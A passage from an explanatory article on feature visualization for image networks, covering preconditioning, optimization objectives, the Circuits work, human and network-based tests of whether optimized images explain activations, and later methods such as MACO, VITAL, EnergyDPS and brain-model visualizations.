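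Nguyen and colleagues estimated the first term with a network trained to restore corrupted data, since the difference between its output and its input points towards more natural images. They needed this because the earlier generator method kept producing nearly the same picture for a class, such as close-ups against a green background for "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, from almost any starting point. The new version produced pictures about as varied as the photographs in the class. But the better the model of p(x), the more an image depends on what photographs look like in general. *Feature Visualization* describes a spectrum from no regularizer, where the search finds adversarial noise, to a very strong one, where it is much like looking through the dataset for real images. With a very strong regularizer, grass may appear next to a lawn mower whether or not the channel responds to grass.

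### Preconditioning

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert chose weak regularizers and changed how the search adjusts the image. Their method represents an image as a sum of waves (its Fourier representation) instead of a grid of pixels. Frequency 1 is a single light-to-dark wave across the image, and frequency 16 is sixteen such waves side by side. Photographs contain much more low-frequency than high-frequency variation, so the program stores a coefficient for each frequency f and multiplies it by 1/f when it builds the image.

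The effect on gradient ascent is larger than it looks. Let g be the gradient for the strength of the wave in the image. By the chain rule, the gradient for the stored coefficient is g/f. A step of size η changes the coefficient by ηg/f, and building the image divides by f again, so the wave itself changes by

ηg / f²

With equal gradients, frequency 16 moves at 1/256 of the rate of frequency 1. Broad shapes form early, and fine noise builds up only if the gradient keeps pushing for it. This is preconditioning: the objective and its peaks stay the same, but some directions become faster than others. (The 2017 images used Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coefficient's steps by the size of its recent gradients. That cancels one of the two factors of f, so the ratio in practice is closer to 1/16.)

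The same trick applies to colour. In photographs the red, green and blue values tend to rise and fall together, so the program replaces them with three combinations that vary independently. *Optimization Visualization* (ryanholbrook, 2021) uses code adapted partly from the researchers' own software. In that code, the first combination is essentially brightness, the second sets red against blue, and the third sets green against red and blue together. One unit of the first changes the image about 3.6 times as much as one unit of the second and 7.5 times as much as one unit of the third, which discourages garish colours but still allows them.

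The recipe for most images in *Feature Visualization* combines this representation with random transformations. It takes 2,560 steps (64 times as many as DeepDream's default), using Adam with a learning rate of 0.05. At each step the program:

1. pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artifacts at the edges;
2. shifts it by up to 16 pixels;
3. rescales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05, chosen at random;
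4. rotates it by a random whole number of degrees from −5 to 5;
5. shifts it again, by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding.

It's unclear whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also changes where it ends. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert gave it exponentially more steps, which suggests that it was slowly approaching a similar result. But preconditioning seemed to reduce noise even when they turned off every other regularizer, which suggests that it leads the search to different peaks.

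A notebook for Lucid, the software library Google later released for this work, lets anyone rerun the comparisons on one channel. The comparisons don't fully separate the effects of each technique. The run with frequency penalties turns the Fourier representation off, but the run with random transformations leaves it on, so the second run shows the combined effect of the transformations and the Fourier representation.

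### What to maximize, and how to get more than one answer

A cleaner search still needs a target, and *Feature Visualization* sets out the main options. Here, a is an activation and s is a class score.

| Target | Quantity to maximize |
| --- | --- |
| A neuron (one channel at one position) | a at that position |
| A channel | average of a over all positions |
| A layer (the DeepDream objective) | sum of a² over all positions and channels |
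| A class, before the softmax | s for that class |
| A class, after the softmax | e^s for that class, divided by the sum of e^s over all classes |

Most of the article's images use the channel objective. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert agree with Simonyan and colleagues that maximizing a class's raw score gives better pictures than maximizing its probability, but they suggest another possible reason, that optimizing through the softmax may just be harder. The problem goes away with a strong learned prior.

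A single optimized image can mislead even when it is free of noise. Channel 143 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a (a name from Google's later software) appears to detect fur, but its optimized image shows eyes above downward-curving edges, which could suggest that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. The researchers then optimized several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some had no eyes and one had edges that curved upwards, but all of them showed fur. Photographs that activate the channel broadly confirmed the fur interpretation, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

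The reward for being different is a diversity term. For each image, the program computes a table G, called a Gram matrix, with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

Gᵢⱼ = Σ aᵢ(x, y) · aⱼ(x, y), summed over all positions (x, y)

An entry is large if the two channels are active in the same places, wherever in the image those places are. The table therefore captures texture and ignores layout. The program writes out each table as one long vector and adds to the objective

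C = − Σ (Gₐ · G_b) / (‖Gₐ‖ ‖G_b‖), summed over all pairs of different images a and b

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when the tables differ only in scale. Maximizing C makes the images less similar.

*Multifaceted Feature Visualization* had instead produced variety by grouping a class's training photographs by similarity, averaging 15 from each group, and starting a separate search from each average. For "bell pepper" this gave red, yellow and green peppers, and for "grocery store" it gave rows of produce and a shopfront. This method finds natural groups but depends on having suitable photographs. The diversity term needs no photographs, but it can produce differences unrelated to the channel, such as stray eyes.

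Some channels respond to things with no common theme. Channel 55 of layer mixed4e, for example, responds to cats, foxes and cars. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert took this as a sign that single channels may not be the right parts to study. The alternative is to treat a layer's activations as coordinates in a space, where any weighted mix of channels is a direction, and to maximize the activation along a chosen direction. When they added a channel for black-and-white images to one for mosaics, they got a black-and-white mosaic. Random directions often seemed meaningful too, but less often than single channels. In 2017 they had almost no idea how to find the best directions.

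### Using the images to explain a classification

An optimized image shows what a channel responds to, but not how the network uses that channel. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) tried to show both. For a given photograph, they listed the most active channels at each position and labeled each with its optimized image, so that a picture of, say, a floppy ear replaced "channel 538". They then estimated each channel's effect on a class score by multiplying the channel's activation by the gradient of the score with respect to that activation. For example, if a floppy-ear channel has an activation of 4, and the "Labrador retriever" score rises by 0.5 for each extra unit of activation, the channel's estimated contribution to the score is 4 × 0.5 = 2 points.

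This is a linear approximation, and it can be wrong if the effect of one channel depends on another. Olah and colleagues acknowledge this and cite research showing that many such methods are unreliable. They picked GoogLeNet because its channels seemed unusually meaningful, so their displays might work less well on other networks.

Google released Lucid alongside the article in March 2018. Lucid is "a kind of spiritual successor to DeepDream", according to its tutorial, and can make both DeepDream images and pictures of single channels. The project is archived and was last changed in February 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Lucent, a version of Lucid for the PyTorch framework, keeps the Fourier representation and independent colours as defaults.

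In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) extended the idea behind preconditioning. Gradient ascent can work on any description of an image, as long as the program can compute how the pixels depend on it. They optimized the weights of a small network that maps positions to colours, which produced pictures resembling paintings made with light. They also optimized the surface texture of a 3D rabbit seen from random angles.

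Their most useful variation for studying networks adds transparency. The program places a partly transparent image over a new random background at each step and multiplies the objective by the average transparency. Making a region opaque then increases the objective only if its content raises the activation enough to offset the lost transparency. The areas that stay transparent have little effect on the neuron's activation. An ordinary optimized image doesn't show which areas these are.

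### Circuits

By 2020 Olah had moved to OpenAI and was studying the connections between channels. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) introduced the Circuits project, which treats a network as a set of features joined by weights into small subnetworks, called circuits. A feature is a direction in a layer, often a single channel. They call their general claims speculative, but they examined some individual features in great detail.

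In layer mixed3b, for instance, they found a family of channels that detect curves, each at a different orientation. Images optimized for these channels show curves, as do the photographs that activate them most. Artificial drawings of curves activate a channel only when the curves are near its orientation, and straight lines and sharp corners have little effect. As a photograph that activates one channel is rotated, that channel's activation fades and the next channel in the family activates instead.

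The other evidence comes from the weights. The weights into a curve channel are positive along the shape of a curve, where they connect it to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Later channels use the curve channels to detect circles and spirals. When the researchers set the weights by hand to follow this account, the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals.

Optimized images are one of seven kinds of evidence. Olah and colleagues say their particular strength is establishing a cause, because everything in the image is there to raise the activation. This is mostly true when the regularizers are weak, though even weak ones affect colour and smoothness. The images can't rule out that the channel also responds to something else, so the researchers also check photographs. Elsewhere in the project, the images serve mainly as names for channels. *A guided tour of the first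 five layers of InceptionV1* uses them this way because hundreds of channel numbers are hard to remember. It also describes a channel in mixed3b that correlates best with cats but seems to detect whiskers pointing left, so a label based on correlation alone would have been misleading.

A larger circuit in GoogLeNet spans four layers and detects dog heads. One chain of channels responds to heads facing left, and a mirror-image chain responds to heads facing right. The two chains inhibit each other at each stage through negative weights, and at the end both feed into channels that respond to a dog's head facing either way. The weights also depend on position, so a channel for a head with a neck responds only if the head is on the correct side of the neck.

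This circuit surprised Olah and colleagues, because a network could also detect dogs, though less precisely, by looking for any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The weights show more structure than the optimized image for one of the final channels, whose impossible geometry could easily suggest such a jumble. But *Zoom In* only outlines the circuit, and leaves the test of editing its weights to a later article.

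Layer mixed4c, the counterpart of the layer DeepDream amplifies by default, has a channel that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the weights spread the car signal over several channels that mainly detect dogs, and no channel detects cars as cleanly. Olah and colleagues call this superposition and think it lets the network represent more features with the same number of channels. A layer with n channels has only n mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, and later layers can distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

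This may also explain channels like mixed4e 55, whose optimized images show cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible feature in common. Such channels make circuits much harder to interpret, since a connection between two channels with five meanings each could stand for 25 different relationships. They also make it risky to rely on a single optimized image. If a channel responds most strongly to dogs, optimization may well produce only a dog, even if the channel also responds to cars.

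## Tests of whether the images explain the network (2020 to 2026)

The main argument for optimized images is that they separate what causes an activation from what accompanies the cause. Dog eyes almost always appear with dog faces, so it is hard to tell from the photographs that activate a channel most whether it responds to the eye or the whole face. An optimized image is supposed to contain only what raises the activation, so optimizing an image for an eye detector should produce eyes without a face. For years, researchers judged this mostly by looking at the images. In 2020, a group based in Tübingen began testing it in experiments with people.

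### Predicting what activates a channel

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues showed people two photographs and asked which one activates a given GoogLeNet channel more. One photograph's activation was among the highest for that channel and the other's was among the lowest. People also saw reference images that activate the channel strongly and others that activate it weakly. These were either images optimized with the 2017 method or photographs from ImageNet, which the researchers had included as a simple baseline.

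In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with optimized references and 92% with photographs. Without references, they did little better than the 50% expected by chance. Photographs also made people more confident and, on the trials they got right, about 3.7 seconds faster. A second experiment with 23 people gave the same overall result, and people who knew convolutional networks well did no better than people who didn't. Photographs also helped more than optimized references on channels hand-picked for being easy to interpret.

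So people can learn something about a channel from the optimized images, but they made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs (18% against 8%). The test may favour photographs somewhat, since the two images people had to choose between were also photographs. Borowski and colleagues used photographs for that choice because people ultimately want to understand how networks handle natural images.

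People can sometimes choose correctly in this kind of test by ruling out an image, without knowing what the unit responds to. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weakly activating references make it obvious that a unit isn't a corn detector, so people can rule out a picture of corn. This shortcut can't explain all of the photographs' advantage, because in a condition with one strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, people still scored 73% with a photograph and 65% with an optimized image.

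None of this directly tests the claim about causes, because an eye detector and a face detector would rank most pairs of photographs the same way. In 2021, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task that should distinguish the two, in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. People had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel responds to eyes, for example, covering the eye should reduce the activation more than covering the ear.

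The study ran more than 12,000 trials with 323 crowdworkers. The main results come from 50 crowdworkers per condition, who had all passed attention checks, and from two of the researchers, who took the test as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers correct | Experts correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nine optimized images | 67% | 69% |
| Nine photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimized images | 67% | 68% |
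| Photographs, blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
| None | 60% | 62% |

References of every kind helped a little, and optimized images helped no more than the others. Two simple rules that ignore the references did almost as well. Picking the copy in which the main object is still visible scored 63%, as did picking the copy whose covered patch had less variation in it. People who saw optimized images also agreed less with one another about individual trials than people who saw photographs (0.14 against 0.33, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

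The task is a fairly coarse test. A square of fixed size may cover only part of the cause, and even the people who designed the experiment never averaged above 73%. The reported error margins suggest that the crowdworkers' results are compatible with a true difference of about five points in either direction between optimized images and photographs. The experiment could therefore have missed a small advantage for the optimized images. But they were supposed to beat photographs on this very question, and the results show no sign that they did.

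### How the network responds to the images

Both experiments depend on people's ability to interpret the images, which could be hard even if an image isolated a cause perfectly. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2024), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a test without human judges. They made optimized images for GoogLeNet's classes with the 2017 method, fed them back into the network, and checked whether the images activated the same units as real photographs of those classes.

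One test measured, for each layer, how strongly the activations for two images correlate. On its scale, two photographs of the same class score 1 on average, and two of different classes score 0. If an optimized image of a cat contains what the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat, such as those for paws and ears, and the pair should score fairly close to 1.

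The optimized images scored close to 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, where a photograph of a cat had about as much in common with an optimized image of a cat as with a photograph of a pizza. The similarity rose only in the last third, nearest to the class score that the images maximize.

A score somewhat below 1 would not be surprising. Photographs of one class tend to share backgrounds as well as objects, and an image that showed only the cause of the activation would lack those backgrounds. Odd colours and textures could also lower the scores in the earliest layers, and Geirhos and colleagues accept such differences. Neither explanation works well for the middle layers, which supposedly respond to parts of objects.

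Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is broader than this check, which covers one method applied to the class outputs of one network. The check doesn't directly test images made for single channels in the middle of the network, the kind the Circuits researchers relied on. Still, the result is a serious problem for the method, because class outputs should be the easy case, since everyone knows what they are supposed to detect.

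Geirhos and colleagues also found that someone with control of a model can alter its visualizations while barely changing its accuracy, so outside auditors shouldn't rely on them. They advise using the images for exploratory work, not confirmatory work. For example, an image can suggest that a channel detects fur, but other evidence is needed to confirm it. The inventors of the 2017 method would probably agree, since they wrote that "by itself, feature visualization will never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

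### What a maximum leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues proved that a better search isn't guaranteed to fix this, because even a perfect search finds only where a function is highest and lowest.

Take an image with just two pixels, x and y, each running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and two units:

f = 0.9x + 0.1y

g = 0.1x + 0.9y

Both units output their minimum, 0, when the whole image is black and their maximum, 1, when it is all white, so a perfect visualization gives the same pictures for both. But when pixel x is white and pixel y is black, f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. The maximum and minimum show that both pixels matter, but not how much each one affects the output.

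A single pixel is enough if the unit can be nonlinear. The functions x, x¹⁰⁰ and 1 − (1 − x)¹⁰⁰ all increase from 0 at black to 1 at white. For a mid-grey pixel (x = 0.5), the first is 0.5, the second is almost 0 and the third is almost 1.

The theorem turns this into a general statement. Suppose someone knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two activations, and uses some rule D to predict the activation for every other image. A very lazy rule is to always guess the midpoint, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that for every rule D and every function f, there is another function f′ with the same maximum and minimum, at the same images, for which

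largest error of D on f′ ≥ ½ (f_max − f_min)

No rule for predicting a new image's activation has a better guarantee than guessing the midpoint between the maximum and minimum. This holds for arbitrary functions, for neural networks (including trained ones), and for functions that only increase. A second theorem shows that no rule can even guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether the activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are narrow, such as a straight line with a single input or, for the easier question, a function known to change slowly enough.

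These theorems cover the worst case. For every unit there is a possible unit that would fool the predictor, but the theorems don't show that training tends to produce such units. Participants in the 2020 experiment answered a version of the easier question, whether a photograph's activation is high or low, made easier still by using photographs from the two extremes. They were right 82% of the time, so real channels must be more regular than the theorems assume. Researchers can also use more than the two extremes, including varied optimized images, photographs and the network's weights. The theorems do rule out relying on a higher peak alone, but they don't apply directly to methods that don't involve finding a peak.

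### Three attempts at repair

The 2017 method works less well on newer and deeper networks, where its images often turn into repetitive patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduced an alternative called MACO. Both methods build an image from waves, each with a strength (magnitude) and a position (phase). The 2017 method adjusts magnitudes and phases, but MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of photographs and changes only the phases, so high-frequency noise can't grow stronger than it is in a photograph.

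*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes MACO as the first method to produce such images for large modern networks without a learned image generator. It remains in use, and *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) uses it to picture the neurons behind a single prediction. But in the original study with people, images for a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, were harder to interpret than images for two convolutional networks. An image can also have natural wave strengths without looking natural, since shuffling the phases of a photograph turns it into cloudy noise with exactly the same strengths.

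*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches the activations of real photographs instead of maximizing an activation. It records how each channel's activations are distributed across about 50 reference photographs at several layers, then changes an image, starting from noise, until its activations have a similar distribution. Suppose a channel has activations of 5, 8, 1 and 6 at four positions in the new image, and the sorted reference values are 0, 1, 2 and 9. The method pairs them by rank, so 1 should become 0, 5 should become 1, 6 should become 2 and 8 should become 9. An image that repeats the same dog head everywhere has too many high activations, and matching the reference distribution lowers most of them.

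For channels inside the network, VITAL also weights each activation by its estimated relevance to the target channel. Grass may appear in many photographs that activate a channel for beaks, but it contributes little to the channel's activation, so the weighting should remove it.

Görgün and colleagues made images for the ImageNet classes in a network called ResNet-50. They then measured how often ResNet-50 and CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, assigned the images to the intended class.

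| Images | ResNet-50 picks the intended class | CLIP picks the intended class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 method | 21.3% | 6.7% |
| MACO | 29.4% | 12.9% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| Photographs that ResNet-50 classifies correctly | – | 69.1% |

In a study with 58 participants, people also rated VITAL's images as a better match for class names and reference photographs, and their descriptions of the images were closer to the correct class. A second study, with 42 participants, followed the protocol of the 2021 experiment. For nine channels inside ResNet-50, people answered correctly 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the 2017 method. Since the 2017 method had scored 67% in the 2021 experiment, the questions in this study must have been much easier. The study also left out photographs, which had done at least as well as optimized images in both earlier experiments.

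Görgün and colleagues don't report the layer-by-layer check from 2024. Their closest result is a plot of a single late layer, in which VITAL's images of five dog breeds fall in the middle of the photographs of the same breed. VITAL would probably do well on the full check, but mostly because it makes the activations in several layers resemble those of photographs. Passing would therefore be weaker evidence than for a method that didn't use the photographs.

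The images also depend heavily on those photographs. Adding 20 pictures from outside the class to the reference set lowered CLIP's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.3%. ResNet-50 still assigned 99.9% of the images to the intended class, so its accuracy can't be used to detect the change in the images. Because the pairing ignores where in the image an activation occurs, VITAL has trouble with objects whose parts need a particular arrangement, such as an ambulance.

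The third repair replaces the single best image with a whole distribution of images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask which distribution reaches a given average activation while staying as close as possible to natural images. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The solution is

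q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is the probability of image x among natural images, s(x) is its activation, β sets how much the activation counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. For example, say that image A is 1,000 times as common as image B, but B's activation is higher by 2. With β = 1, B gains a factor of e² ≈ 7.4, and A is still about 135 times as likely to appear. With β = 5, B gains a factor of about 22,000 and becomes 22 times as likely as A. As β grows without limit, only the image with the highest activation is left, as in ordinary activation maximization.

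Their program, EnergyDPS, draws images from this distribution using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the program also adjusts the picture to increase the activation. The gradient of log q is ∇ log p + β ∇s, with one term for natural images and one for the target, as in the formula that Nguyen, Clune and colleagues used in 2016.

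Zhou, Luo and colleagues compared the methods on 100 features of DINOv3, a recent image network, after tuning each method to reach similar activations. Four people rated how clearly each set of four images showed a shared concept, on a scale from 1 to 4, without knowing which method had made the set. EnergyDPS averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. Evaluations by two AI models also favored EnergyDPS, and the raters' descriptions of its images agreed more with one another.

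Raters can agree and still be wrong, though. The study didn't test whether people could use their descriptions to predict activations, and its main experiments don't include the 2024 check. Like any strong regularizer, the diffusion model may also add things that merely appear alongside a feature, such as a car around a wheel. Zhou, Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may similarly favour natural-looking images and miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

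All three repairs make better-looking images, but the evidence so far doesn't show that any of them passes the check for the right reason.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

The DINOv3 features in that comparison came from a variant of a sparse autoencoder, not from individual channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers use it to split up channels that respond to several unrelated things, such as the one in GoogLeNet for cats, foxes and cars. This gives them a way to find meaningful directions in a layer, which the 2017 researchers lacked, and activation maximization can then make a picture of each direction.

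In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) optimized images to activate features of a small network trained on ten ImageNet classes. One image developed from noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Flovik used heat maps to check which parts of real photographs activated the features, then changed the network's weights to see what the features did. Weakening the feature for churches reduced the network's accuracy on churches to nearly zero and hardly affected the other classes.

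Geirhos and colleagues recommend this approach, in which the image provides a first guess and other methods test it. The weight edits are strong evidence that the features matter to the network's decisions. They provide less evidence about the optimized images, since weakening the church feature would have had the same effect whatever its picture looked like. With only ten classes, it was also fairly easy to guess what each feature represented. When Flovik tried 100 classes, the classes shared more of their features and the edits had more side effects.

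*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies DeepDream's method to features inside diffusion models. One feature produced human figures from several random starts, and its dataset examples also showed them. But the feature's activation peaked at several stages of image generation, and at the highest peak it was less often among the most active features than at the others. The stage of highest activation is therefore a poor guide to when a feature is normally in use.

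*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) makes pictures of features in a network that analyses images of patients' nerve cells. The method for making these pictures includes a penalty that encourages dark backgrounds, so their darkness comes partly from the penalty.

### Models of the brain

Nobody knows in advance what most channels respond to. But neuroscientists know roughly what many areas of the visual cortex respond to, so models that predict brain activity from images offer a useful test.

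In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) used brain scans of people watching film clips to build a model that predicts brain responses from the activations of Inception V3, a successor to GoogLeNet. They then made images that maximized the predicted response of particular brain areas. Images for face areas contained eyes and mouths, and images for scene areas contained buildings and streets.

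They also showed the images to people in a scanner. In each of two participants, four of the five target areas responded more to the images made to activate them than to images made for other areas, although the difference was statistically significant in only three areas for one person and one for the other. Images made from the average of four people's models also worked on four new people, with significant differences in three areas. This shows that the images contain something the areas respond to, but not that they contain only that, because ordinary photographs of faces would also activate a face area more than pictures of streets do.

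Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, tried a larger model from Meta that predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the cortex. They made still images for seven areas, using the same settings and five random starts for each. The images for early visual areas showed small edges, and those for later areas showed larger curves. The images for the motion area showed streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph. All five images for the face area had some facial features.

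The results for the place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, were less clear. All five runs produced parallel straight lines, which Bladon and Bent decline to call scenes. Someone who didn't already know what the area does might well have taken it for a line detector.

Even the successful face images differ from typical faces in the response the model predicts. The optimized image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for the one face photograph the researchers tested. A colour version reached 0.343, but part of that came from fine pink and teal texture laid over the face. The clearest face the researchers produced did not have the highest activation.

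Bladon and Bent therefore recommend choosing a representative image by looking at several runs instead of taking the one with the highest score. This is reasonable for the face area, where everyone knows what to look for, but riskier for an unfamiliar channel, because the image that looks clearest to a researcher may be the one that best fits what the researcher expected.
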